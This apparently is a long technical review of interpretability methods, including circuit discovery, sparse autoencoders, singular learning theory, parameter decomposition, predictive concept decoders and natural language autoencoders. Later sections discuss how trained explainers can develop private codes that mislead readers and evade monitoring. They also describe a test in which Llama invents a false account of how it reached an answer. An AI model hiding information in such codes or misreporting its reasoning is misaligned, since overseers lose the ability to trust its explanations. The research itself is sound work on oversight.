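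For each of the 85 perfect circuits, Méloux and colleagues listed every way to assign logic gates to its neurons that was consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that passed every swap test. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

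One neuron can have several interpretations because its activation contains more information than a true-or-false value. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 across the four input pairs. With a cutoff between 0 and 1, it computes "or", and with a cutoff between 1 and 2, it computes "and". Either interpretation can be consistent if the gates assigned to later neurons fit it. Some of the 45,500 interpretations may therefore be different simplifications of the same arithmetic rather than rival mechanisms. But the 85 circuits use different sets of neurons and connections, so this explanation does not apply to them.

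As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though Méloux and colleagues searched only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

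The criterion only required a circuit to give the right yes-or-no answer, not to match the full network's numerical output. A stricter criterion would probably reject many of the 85.

### Different analysts, different circuits

Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, so researchers use approximate methods that involve many choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven of these choices in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They included how to score connections, what to replace removed activations with, how to measure a circuit's success and where to set the cutoff. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale wanted to know whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

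Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program described each circuit by its size and by whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers. The descriptions differed for 73 per cent of pairs of circuits. The most common description was a large circuit in early layers, which fitted 41 per cent of the circuits, followed by a small circuit in late layers, which fitted 28 per cent. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their combined connections.

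Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. About 18 per cent of all pairs had one circuit of each size, and such a pair can share at most 0.1 per cent of its connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement fell from 73 to 27 per cent. Random circuits matched for size disagreed 38 per cent of the time, so the discovered circuits contain some information.

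Many of the circuits were also poor explanations. The smallest answered correctly only about 51 per cent of the time, compared with up to 95 per cent for larger ones. The study shows that defensible choices lead to conflicting statements, but not that all the resulting circuits reproduce the output equally well. Méloux and colleagues provide better evidence that different circuits can do so, though only in tiny networks. Mahale's results cover one model and one task, and a planned repetition on Pythia-160M had not yet been run.

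### Flat directions and separate alternatives

The sloppy-model account applies to tools that can change gradually, so it should apply to the direction or subspace that DAS learns. Training should only loosely constrain a component of that direction or subspace if the later layers hardly respond to it and the inputs hardly differ along it. Comparing the subspaces learned from several seeds would test this prediction.

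A circuit either contains a connection or does not, so there is no small step between two circuits and no curvature to measure. The 85 XOR circuits are more like separate minima than points in a flat valley. They all have zero error, so more data of the same kind cannot decide between them. They still resemble sloppy models in that parts of a network can replace one another, and requiring the network to do more tasks narrows the choice, much as new kinds of experiment do for a model of a cell. But the theory of sloppy models characteristically predicts sensitivities spread evenly over many powers of ten, and this pattern has no obvious counterpart in a list of circuits.

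Sloppiness does not explain the other results either. In the two-dimensional example, the loss fixes the misleading direction precisely. Flexible maps may well have many flat directions, but they fit untrained networks because they can do the computation themselves. The analysts in Mahale's study used different measures of success, which changed what counted as a good circuit, so they were not minimising the same loss.

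### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating all such explanations as statistical estimates. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it had not corrected for the number of comparisons. In a similar case described in the paper, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

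On this view, an explanation is a simplified model of the network. The researcher has to state which questions it should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. For DAS, the questions are about the outcomes of swaps, the allowed explanations are subspaces matched to an algorithm's variables, and the error is the share of wrong predictions. The researcher should also report the uncertainty and compare the result with a meaningful alternative, such as the same analysis of a randomised network.

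The paper distinguishes ordinary estimation error from non-identifiability. Error bars for one explanation do not show whether other explanations fit equally well. In Mahale's study, fixing the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, reduced the disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points. An analyst who varied only the prompts would probably have missed most of the disagreement.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes different remedies for two sources of non-identifiability. If too many models fit the same data, researchers should restrict the kinds of explanation they allow. DAS does this by allowing only rotations. If the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour, researchers should ask more questions about it, usually with more specific interventions. For example, the MLP direction in GPT-2 passed one swap test but looked doubtful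 once Makelov and colleagues also swapped the whole activation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and Méloux and colleagues both accept that an explanation need not be unique if researchers only want to predict or control the output. The diagonal direction in the two-dimensional example would be good enough for control, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which part of the network to monitor.

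## Flat directions in a network's weights and tools that split the weights into parts

The tools described so far take the network's weights as given. But those weights also come from training on an output loss, so they have their own flat directions. Explaining a network through its weights therefore requires working out which details of the weights affect its behaviour.

### Many networks, similar paths

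Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared networks by their predictions instead of their weights. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The configurations differed in architecture, size, training algorithm, regularisation and random start. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, giving 151,407 saved copies, and recorded the probabilities each copy gave to the ten classes on every training image. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 have nine free values, so a network's predictions for all 50,000 images are a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions.

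They then looked for a small number of dimensions that preserve the distances between these points. On their measure of how well the distances are preserved, three dimensions scored 76 per cent and fifty scored 98 per cent. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, with 792 saved networks, the corresponding scores were 84 and 96 per cent. Different architectures followed distinguishable paths through this space, but the training algorithm and regularisation made little difference. Networks that had first learned random labels started far from the others but soon joined the same path.

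The networks still make different predictions on new images, where the median error ranged from 9.6 per cent for a large residual network to 39.7 per cent for a fully connected one. The comparison used training images, and most of the networks eventually label nearly all of these correctly, so their paths have to end close together. It is surprising that the paths are also so similar before they reach that point.

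### The data's own spectrum

A sum of exponentials has a thin model manifold because it can produce only a limited range of curves. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) argue that deep networks need a different explanation, since a large enough network can fit even random labels. They attribute the manifold's low dimension to the data. In images, text and sound, the eigenvalues of the inputs' correlation matrix fall steeply across many powers of ten, so a few patterns account for most of the variation.

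They worked this out for linear models, whose training paths on CIFAR-10 resemble those of deep networks. If r is the list of prediction errors on the training inputs, each step of gradient descent changes it to

r − αKr

where α is the step size and K is the correlation matrix of the inputs. As in the three-axis example for SAEs, the error therefore shrinks quickly along eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues and slowly along the others. Weak patterns in the inputs also contribute little to the predictions in the first place. Training thus moves the predictions mainly along a few directions that the data determine.

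In this analysis, larger random starting weights and longer training each spread the paths over more dimensions. Extending the analysis from linear models to deep networks depends on the resemblance between their paths, which is close but imperfect.

The same calculation shows why models with different weights can make the same predictions. If one pixel is black in every training image, its weight in a linear model always multiplies zero, so training leaves the weight at its random starting value. If the pixel is grey in a few images, the weight has a small effect and is sloppy rather than free. In deep networks, too, most eigenvalues of the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are tiny. Some are exactly zero because of symmetries, such as scaling up the weights into a ReLU neuron and scaling down the weights out of it by the same factor.

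### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* describes flatness by volume instead of by eigenvalues. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ, which is not an eigenvalue here, is called the *learning coefficient*. The *local learning coefficient* is the same exponent for the volume around one particular minimum.

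If a weight w adds w² to the loss, the range of allowed values is 2√ε wide, so the weight contributes ½ to λ. A weight with no effect contributes nothing. In simple cases, 2λ is therefore the number of weights that matter. The theory is most useful where the Hessian is misleading. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero. The loss is then proportional to a²b², and λ is ½, as for one ordinary weight, because the product ab has to be small. The Hessian at a = b = 0 suggests that neither weight matters, because every second derivative there is zero.

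The theory treats a sloppy direction differently from an exactly flat one because any positive curvature eventually matters as ε goes to zero. Three weights with Hessian eigenvalues of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 therefore have the same learning coefficient as three equally stiff ones.

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) propose two changes to make the theory suit real networks. First, they replace the training loss with a *behavioural loss*, the average squared difference between the original network's outputs and those of a network with altered weights. An altered network can have the same training loss as the original and still compute a different function, but if its behavioural loss is zero, its outputs match the original's on every training input. Second, they keep ε at a chosen size instead of letting it go to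 zero. They call twice the resulting coefficient the *effective parameter count*.

At a fixed tolerance ε, sloppy directions are not counted if the weights have a limited range. Suppose each of the three weights above lies between −1 and 1. The effective count is about 1 at a tolerance of 0.05, about 2 at 0.0005, and 3 once the tolerance is far below 0.00005. If some directions are exactly flat and the others are stiff, the count stays the same over a wide range of tolerances. If the spectrum is evenly spread, the count keeps rising as the tolerance falls, so the number of weights that matter depends on how accurately one wants to reproduce the behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues say that choosing ε is an open problem, and suggest basing it on the differences between networks trained from several seeds.

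*On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) makes a similar distinction for statistical models in general. A model can have fewer effective dimensions than parameters without being exactly singular, because its structure limits some combinations of parameters more tightly than the data do.

### Whether the limit applies to real networks

The online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the theory's mathematics but doubts that its limit describes real networks. The theorems hold as the amount of data goes to infinity while the number of weights stays fixed, and the data needed may grow exponentially with the number of weights. The flat directions must also be exactly flat. A slight mismatch between the network and its task usually gives them some curvature, except for those due to symmetries, and the curved directions then count as ordinary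 ones in the limit.

The essay's best example is a linear network in which the product of two weight matrices must equal a target matrix. The theory gives a special prediction if some of the target's singular values are exactly zero and the others are clearly larger. But in trained networks, the singular values of weight matrices fall roughly as a power of their rank, with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5. With an exponent of 0.4, the thousandth singular value is still 6 per cent of the first, and no gap separates large values from small ones. According to the essay, treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong prediction for how learning depends on the amount of data, though it only sketches the calculation.

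This is a good argument against using the limit, but not against measuring at a fixed tolerance. The essay's author values such measurements and would prefer to describe them in the language of thermodynamics. Bushnaq and colleagues had dropped the limit for a related reason. Without the limit, the two descriptions of flatness are much closer than their different terms make them seem.

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) describes one such method. It samples many sets of weights near the trained ones, favouring those with a low loss, and records how the loss on each input varies. If the losses on two inputs rise and fall together, the network probably processes the inputs in related ways. Adam and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for each task. Losses varied together within each task and almost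 independently between tasks. The method finds related inputs without relying on one exact set of weights, but it does not identify the mechanism those inputs share.

### A basis without the flat directions

Bushnaq and colleagues' 2024 paper also describes three ways in which a network's weights can have exactly flat directions:

- **Activations that never vary in some direction.** If no activation x has a component along u, adding a multiple of auᵀ to the next weight matrix changes nothing, whatever the vector a.
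- **Gradients that never point in some direction.** If the later layers do not respond to a direction v, a weight matrix can write any small amount along v without affecting the output.
- **ReLU neurons that are on for the same inputs.** Such neurons act together as a linear map, so one can mix their incoming weights slightly and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights.

The first two conditions are the same ones that leave components of an SAE's encoder and decoder vectors free, but here they apply to the network itself. Bushnaq and colleagues propose describing the network in a way that does not change when its weights move along these flat directions. They hope this description will be easier to interpret.

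*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tests a practical version. The method first finds the principal components of a layer's activations and drops those with no variance. It then computes the gradients of the next layer's activations with respect to this layer's, uses the singular vectors of these gradients as new axes, and drops any axis with no effect on the next layer. This resembles using the eigenvectors of the output metric, but measures effects on the next layer instead of the final output.

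The method worked on a network for modular addition and on a CIFAR-10 classifier. In the addition network, groups of strongly connected axes corresponded to the separate frequencies the network uses to add, although Apollo Research, where most of the work was done, calls the published graph cherry-picked. The method did not help with language models. Compared with principal components alone, it made the connections between layers only slightly sparser in a model with a million parameters and no sparser in GPT-2 small. It found no interpretable features in either model.

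One reader wondered whether saturated attention, which blocks gradients, caused this. One of the researchers doubted it, because averaging gradients along a path of activations had given similar results. He suspected instead that language models use more features than an activation has entries, so no set of perpendicular axes can separate them. There may also have been little to remove, since most of the directions in a language model are only nearly flat.

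The axes were uninterpretable even though they are reproducible. They come from a fixed calculation with no random start, so anyone who repeats it on the same data gets the same axes, up to sign, as long as the singular values are distinct.

### Parts that add up to the weights

*Parameter decomposition* looks for parts in the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that different weights can produce the same behaviour, so parts that merely reproduce a network's behaviour need not be parts of that network. They therefore require the parts to add up to the real weights. Their method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, has three losses:

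1. a *faithfulness loss*, the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the parts;
2. an output loss, which compares the network's output on each input with the output produced by only the few parts that seem most important there;
3. a *simplicity loss*, which favours parts made of low-rank matrices.

In some experiments, they also matched the original network's hidden activations, because the selected parts could otherwise reach the right output through a different computation. In end-to-end SAEs, loss terms that match downstream activations serve the same purpose.

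This method takes a great deal of memory, because every part is as large as the whole network, and its results depend heavily on how many parts one selects. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one *subcomponents*:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads the activation along V and writes along U. A small trained function predicts its importance g on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number m between g and 1 and trains to keep the network's output the same. A subcomponent with g = 1 thus stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. A penalty on the importances favors using few subcomponents on each input. The method also keeps the faithfulness loss.

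In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues extended this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They added an adversary, which adjusts the strengths of unimportant subcomponents to change the output as much as possible. They also added a leftover matrix to the subcomponents of each weight matrix, so that the sum exactly equals the real weights. The resulting decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 needed per token.

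### What the sum fixes and what it leaves free

The faithfulness loss fixes the sum of the subcomponents even along directions that have no effect on the output, where an output loss cannot. But it does not determine how to divide that sum among the subcomponents. If a 768-by-768 matrix has 1,000 subcomponents, they contain 1,536,000 numbers, while matching their sum to the matrix imposes only 589,824 constraints.

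In an extreme example from Bushnaq and colleagues, a decomposition has a separate invented part for each training input, which produces the right output on that input alone. One more part, equal to the real weights minus all the invented parts, is labeled unimportant on every input. The parts add up to the real weights, and the important part always gives the right output, but the decomposition is only a lookup table. Requiring the output to stay correct when any combination of unimportant parts is removed excludes this decomposition, because the parts invented for other inputs would interfere when left in.

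The same requirement decides how far ordinary subcomponents can vary. For any number a, one can replace

U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ with U₁(V₁ + aV₂)ᵀ + (U₂ − aU₁)V₂ᵀ

The sum stays the same, but one subcomponent now reads differently and the other writes differently. If they have strengths m₁ and m₂, the matrix's output changes by a(m₁ − m₂)(V₂ · x)U₁. For a small a, and with the importances held fixed, the second-order expansion used for SAEs gives

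rise in output loss ≈ ½a² E[(m₁ − m₂)² · (V₂ · x)² · U₁ᵀGU₁]

where G is the output metric at the matrix's output. This assumes that the masked network otherwise reproduces the output exactly. On inputs that need both subcomponents, both strengths are 1, so the rise is zero. With random strengths, the average of (m₁ − m₂)² is 1/3 on inputs that need exactly one of them and 1/6 on inputs that need neither. An adversary can raise either figure to as much as 1.

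The division of the weights can therefore still be sloppy in two ways, even though their total is not. If the network always needs two subcomponents together, the exchange between them leaves the loss exactly unchanged, and no adversary can change that. If it needs them on different inputs, the exchange raises the loss, but only slightly wherever writing along U₁ hardly affects the output.

Experiments on toy networks fit this account. In one network, five inputs pass through two hidden values, and each input uses its own column of weights. Since the columns matter on different inputs, the stochastic method should recover them. It did, with an average cosine of 1.000 to the true columns, and the result held with different training seeds.

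Another toy network has an output matrix that every input uses as a whole. The stochastic method split it into 50 subcomponents that were all important together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey note that these "need not align with any particular basis", so they can be mixed with one another, which leaves 2,450 numbers free, not counting changes of length. The older, attribution-based method had split the same matrix into 100 parts, roughly one for each input feature. Bushnaq and colleagues blame that split on a poor choice of how many parts to select. But their stochastic method did much the same when the penalty on importance was too strong, so the settings also influence the division. In deeper toy networks, the results depended on the random seed.

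### Agreement between seeds in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared decompositions of their language model across seeds. For each vector in one run, they found the most similar vector in the other and averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders, including *cross-layer* transcoders, whose features each write to several layers.

| Tool | Trained to match | Average best cosine |
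|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | Activations | 0.81 |
| Transcoders | Output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Activations | 0.61 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Output | 0.35 |
| Subcomponents, reading vectors V | Output and weights | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents, writing vectors U | Output and weights | 0.48 |
| Whole subcomponents UVᵀ | Output and weights | 0.28 |
| Subcomponents grouped into components | Output and weights | 0.32 |

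The transcoder rows are further evidence that output losses leave directions poorly determined, since switching from an activation loss to an output loss nearly halves the agreement. The subcomponents agree slightly better than the output-trained transcoders, so requiring them to add up to the real weights may help a little, but they are still much less reproducible than activation-trained transcoders. Their agreement of 0.28 looks worse than it is, because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the cosine between their reading vectors times the cosine between their writing vectors. If both are 0.53, the product is 0.28. Before training, the agreement was 0.01.

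Grouping subcomponents that the model needs together should remove the exact freedom to mix them, because mixing does not change their sum. But agreement rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. Either this freedom explains little of the disagreement, or the groups were poor. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune the grouping carefully.

The number of subcomponents is much better determined than their directions. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their features. Their evidence that subcomponents do not split is less convincing. Only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 per cent for transcoders. But a match required a cosine above 0.5 between writing vectors, and even runs that differ only in seed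 average 0.48, so few subcomponents would have several matches whether or not they split.

A subcomponent can be useful without being unique. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one matrix that were active mainly on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the writing vector of one so that it raised the probability of "o", and the model began to produce surprised faces. If the model needs several of the six together, another run might split their function differently, but the edit requires only a reading vector that is active on emoticons and almost nowhere else. However, low-rank fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

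Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much to rely on agreement between seeds, and suggest that a network may have a whole space of equally good decompositions. Their results cannot yet settle this, because the decomposition does not fully meet its own criterion. The adversary changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 40 after 320 steps. The researchers argue that requiring complete resistance to the adversary would be too strict, since it can add up many small interfering effects that would normally cancel. But they expect that much greater resistance is possible, and training that achieved it might rule out some of the decompositions that now seem equally good.

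## Assistants trained to predict behaviour from activations

With the tools described so far, a person has to interpret the features or subcomponents. Some newer tools instead train a second network to interpret them and answer questions about the language model in English. Training can then change both the features or subcomponents and how the second network interprets them.

### Sixteen concepts per token

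*Predictive Concept Decoders*, from the research lab Transluce, describes such a tool for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its *encoder* compresses each activation a from one of the model's middle layers into 16 active *concepts* out of 32,768:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b)

This part has the same form as a TopK SAE, with the rows of W_enc as encoder directions and the columns of W_emb as decoder directions. However, a′ goes into the *decoder*, here a whole language model (a copy of Llama with a low-rank adapter), rather than back into the original model.

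Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers cut passages of web text into three segments of 16 tokens. Llama processes the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle one, and the decoder has to predict the last:

loss = −Σ ln p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, a′)

Here sₜ is the t-th token of the last segment. In the first stage, the researchers train the encoder and the adapter together. In the second, they freeze the encoder and train only the adapter, mainly to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

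The target in the first stage is the actual web text, not Llama's prediction. A concept can therefore lower the loss by helping to predict the text, even if Llama doesn't use that concept. The researchers also tried training the decoder to match Llama's probabilities, but the results were slightly worse. The second stage does use Llama's behaviour, but the concepts are fixed by then.

In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts "died", meaning that they were never among the top 16 for any token. The prediction loss then gives their vectors no gradient at all. To revive them, the researchers added an auxiliary loss. For each activation, it takes the 500 inactive concepts whose encoder directions wᵢ have the largest dot product with a, and adds

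−(ε/500) Σ wᵢ · a, with ε = 0.0001

Lowering this term pushes each of these directions towards a until the concept becomes active again. The term kept over 90 per cent of concepts active and made them easier to describe in long runs. But the push depends only on the activations and the direction's previous position, so the prediction loss does not affect where a revived concept restarts.

### How a private code can arise

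Concepts, like SAE features, get their labels from the texts on which they are most active. The decoder receives much more information than the labels convey, including weak activations, exact strengths and combinations of concepts. Suppose a concept labelled "Paris" has a strength of 2.0 in texts about politics and 2.5 in texts about food. The decoder can learn to use this difference, which the label doesn't show. The encoder and decoder then share a code that a person reading the labels would misinterpret.

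An end-to-end SAE has less of this freedom because the layers that process its reconstruction are fixed. The earlier curvature formula for encoder vectors has the same form for these assistants, but G now comes from the trained decoder, so training can also change which directions are stiff.

The limit of 16 concepts is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A choice of 16 concepts out of 32,768 can convey about 196 bits, while one token from Llama's vocabulary takes about 17. The concept list for a single token could in principle encode 11 tokens of text, even without the concepts' strengths. The encoder's simplicity is probably a stronger constraint, because a linear map followed by TopK cannot compute an arbitrary code.

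The encoder also never receives the question. It can't pass on a ready-made answer, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions. This favours general facts about the text but does not determine how the concepts represent them.

The strongest constraint may be the starting point. The decoder starts as a copy of Llama, and training changes only its adapter. W_emb starts as the transpose of W_enc, so a′ begins as a rough, partial copy of the activation. One experiment suggests that the decoder stays close to this starting point. After training, the researchers removed the bottleneck and gave the decoder raw activations, which it had never received before. It could still answer questions, which it should not have been able to do if it could read only a private code. For one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into giving harmful information), it recognised the harmful request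 more than three times as often as with the bottleneck.

The same test also gives weak evidence of drift. On questions about users, removing the bottleneck helped after 18 million training tokens but hurt after 36 million and 72 million. *Predictive Concept Decoders* takes this as a sign that the encoder had learned to pass on information more effectively. The decoder may also have become more dependent on that encoder.

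Training the pair again with another seed would show how far these constraints determine the concepts, but the paper reports no such comparison. Close agreement between the two sets of concepts would be surprising, because the rows of W_enc start at random and even end-to-end SAEs with a fixed reader differ between seeds.

### Interpretability scores that stop rising

The researchers scored concepts in two ways. For the first score, one model wrote a description of each concept and another used the description to predict where the concept would be active in new text. The second score measured whether any single concept could distinguish users with a given attribute from users without it. Both scores rose with more training data, then began to level off at around 100 million tokens.

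The researchers trained several SAEs on the same text to find the cause. The new tool scored better than SAEs trained on reconstruction with fewer than 36 million tokens, but reconstruction SAEs with 50 active features overtook it with more. SAEs trained on KL divergence levelled off as the new tool did, whether the divergence covered the current tokens or later ones, and their second score fell as the data increased.

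The KL-trained SAEs have no trained decoder, so a private code cannot explain their plateau. The output-based objective is the more likely cause. The researchers suggest that KL divergence may be too "easy" to optimise and so provide too little signal for learning the concepts. This fits the theory of sloppy models. It is a less complete explanation for the new tool, because that tool's prediction loss fell steadily during training. Some of the later improvement in prediction evidently did not make the concepts easier to describe.

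With 16 active features, reconstruction SAEs scored about as well as the new tool, and they were clearly better only with 50. The plateau is therefore evidence that training on output loss makes poor use of additional features and data, but it does not show that reconstruction always gives more interpretable features.

### What "Jeff" stands for

In one example, Llama has a hidden instruction that the user is male, and the user asks about the warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The decoder receives concepts only from the user's message and has to identify which gender Llama is assuming. The relevant active concepts are labelled "the token 'Jeff' when it is part of names or geographical references" and "the name 'Luis' in various contexts". Neither name appears in the conversation. In a similar example with a female user, the labels contain the words "girl", "she" and "gender".

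One innocent explanation is that the "Jeff" concept responds to anything male, and most strongly to men's names, so a label based on its strongest examples is too narrow. Alternatively, joint training may have given a concept for one name a second use as a signal for "male". The prediction loss does not distinguish these cases, because the decoder can learn either meaning. Checking whether the concept is weakly active in other texts about men would help to tell them apart. If a second training run used "Luis" and "Peter" instead, the choice of names would be arbitrary, even if both decoders answered correctly.

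Another experiment suggests that what helps the decoder differs from what helps people. The researchers replaced the encoder with the frozen encoder of their best reconstruction SAE and trained only the decoder. This version answered questions about users poorly. Yet when they added a known concept, such as "oceans", to Llama's activations, the SAE's most active features had more relevant labels on average than the jointly trained concepts did. A private code would produce this pattern, but so would an SAE that leaves out information the decoder needs.

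*Predictive Concept Decoders* also uses concept labels to check surprising answers. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, an active concept had a label that mentioned legal contexts. The paper calls this independent evidence because a separate procedure wrote the labels. But the decoder's answer depends on the same concepts. This label also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless prompts too.

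A second case has better support. Llama often judges 9.11 to be greater than 9.9. The decoder attributed this to times and dates in about 30 per cent of its answers, and date-related concepts were active over 90 per cent of the time. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons in Llama corrects the error, and that intervention does not depend on the decoder or on anyone's labels.

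### The case for training on prediction

Jacob Steinhardt and his co-authors defend this approach with arguments that do not require the concepts to be unique. They argue that explaining a large network by hand does not scale, whereas researchers can check predictions of its behaviour automatically and use the results for training. On this view, an assistant that predicts well must have learned something true about the network, and linear directions are useful because people can inspect them, whether or not they are the "true" structure of the activations. They compare the encoder to a helper whose concepts have to be legible to the decoder. If the decoder were a person, the concepts would be legible to people by design.

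This is a good argument for judging the assistant by its answers. In one test, the researchers gave Llama the answer to a difficult question about prime numbers and told it to pretend it had worked the answer out. When asked how it got the answer, Llama usually invented a clever method, while the decoder often revealed the hint. This result is useful even if another run would rely on different concepts. But the version without the bottleneck did best on this test, and it has no list of concepts to inspect.

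The argument gives weaker support for interpreting the concepts, because a person sees only the labels. The paper itself describes the decoder as a "very rough" proxy for a human reader.

*Concept-bottleneck models* show that a trained reader can depart far from the human meaning of a concept, even when it is trained on that meaning. These models first predict human-chosen concepts, then classify the input using only those predictions. In an informal experiment on photographs of 200 bird species, the concepts were features such as a spotted wing. The model identified about 70 per cent of birds when its two halves were trained together, and about 40 per cent when they were trained one after the other. When the experimenter replaced the predicted concepts with human annotations, accuracy fell to about 15 per cent for the jointly trained model and 30 per cent for the other. Joint training had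 put extra information about the species into the concept values.

The hidden code was also largely reproducible. Two jointly trained models could use each other's concept values with little loss of accuracy, even though the parts that predicted and read the concepts had started from different random values. But both models had started from the same pretrained image network, and models trained entirely from scratch did not share a code. Every decoder in Transluce's tool starts from the same Llama, so agreement between seeds would not rule out a private code there.

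### Bottlenecks made of text

A tool whose bottleneck is ordinary English needs no separate labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such tools on several of Anthropic's Claude models. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two adapted copies of the language model. The *verbaliser* turns an activation h into a short text z, and the *reconstructor* R turns the text back into an activation. Training lowers

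‖h − R(z)‖²

Because this is a reconstruction loss, it leaves mainly the text underdetermined. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no score based on reconstruction can detect a consistent change in the meanings of words. If the verbaliser swapped "male" and "female" throughout its text and the reconstructor reversed the swap, every reconstructed activation would stay the same, so the swap is an exact symmetry of the loss.

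Whether the code is readable depends on where training starts and on a penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbaliser for moving away from the style of those summaries. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for private codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning. Denamganaï compared descriptions with the texts using a reconstructor trained for a different language model. It did no worse than the original reconstructor of a tool trained on Qwen2.5-7B, but the original reconstructor of a tool trained on Gemma-3-12B did better in some tests, which suggests that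 this tool used some private conventions.

The clearest examples of private codes come from artificial data. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used template texts in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the pair developed false claims that the reconstruction depended on. With an independently trained reconstructor, the share of these claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims still affected it, so the second reconstructor was not simply worse.

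### Which parts of the text the loss checks

A text can also be false without containing a code, if the loss hardly depends on what it states. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in texts written by the Qwen tool to false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse, although the tool reconstructed activations well overall. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Paraphrasing the texts did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction. The loss therefore constrains the general subject of a text fairly well, but hardly constrains most of the details. A linear probe also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general subject, so the verbaliser often seems to supply details that the activation does not contain.

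The last token of the input seems to matter a lot. Texts from the openly released tools usually end with a paragraph about it. For Gemma 3 12B, *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that removing this paragraph increased the reconstruction error far more than removing the two before it. Another informal study, *NLA thought anchors*, found that the first sentence mattered most, so the pattern may depend on the tool or the activations tested.

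Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much the final text depends on the starting summaries. They trained one tool on Claude's usual summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false:

| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
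| Usual | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two tools reconstructed activations almost equally well, but the first made about ten times as many plausible claims. Its claims also became less plausible as its reconstructions improved. The false summaries usually still included the correct last token, which may explain much of the second tool's success. A tool that Zhang and Turner trained on only the final paragraphs of the summaries explained 67 per cent of the variance.

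Training removes text that carries no information about the activation. In another run, every starting summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because the texts have a length limit and a constant sentence wastes space. A false statement that varies with the activation can survive, since the reconstructor can learn what it stands for.

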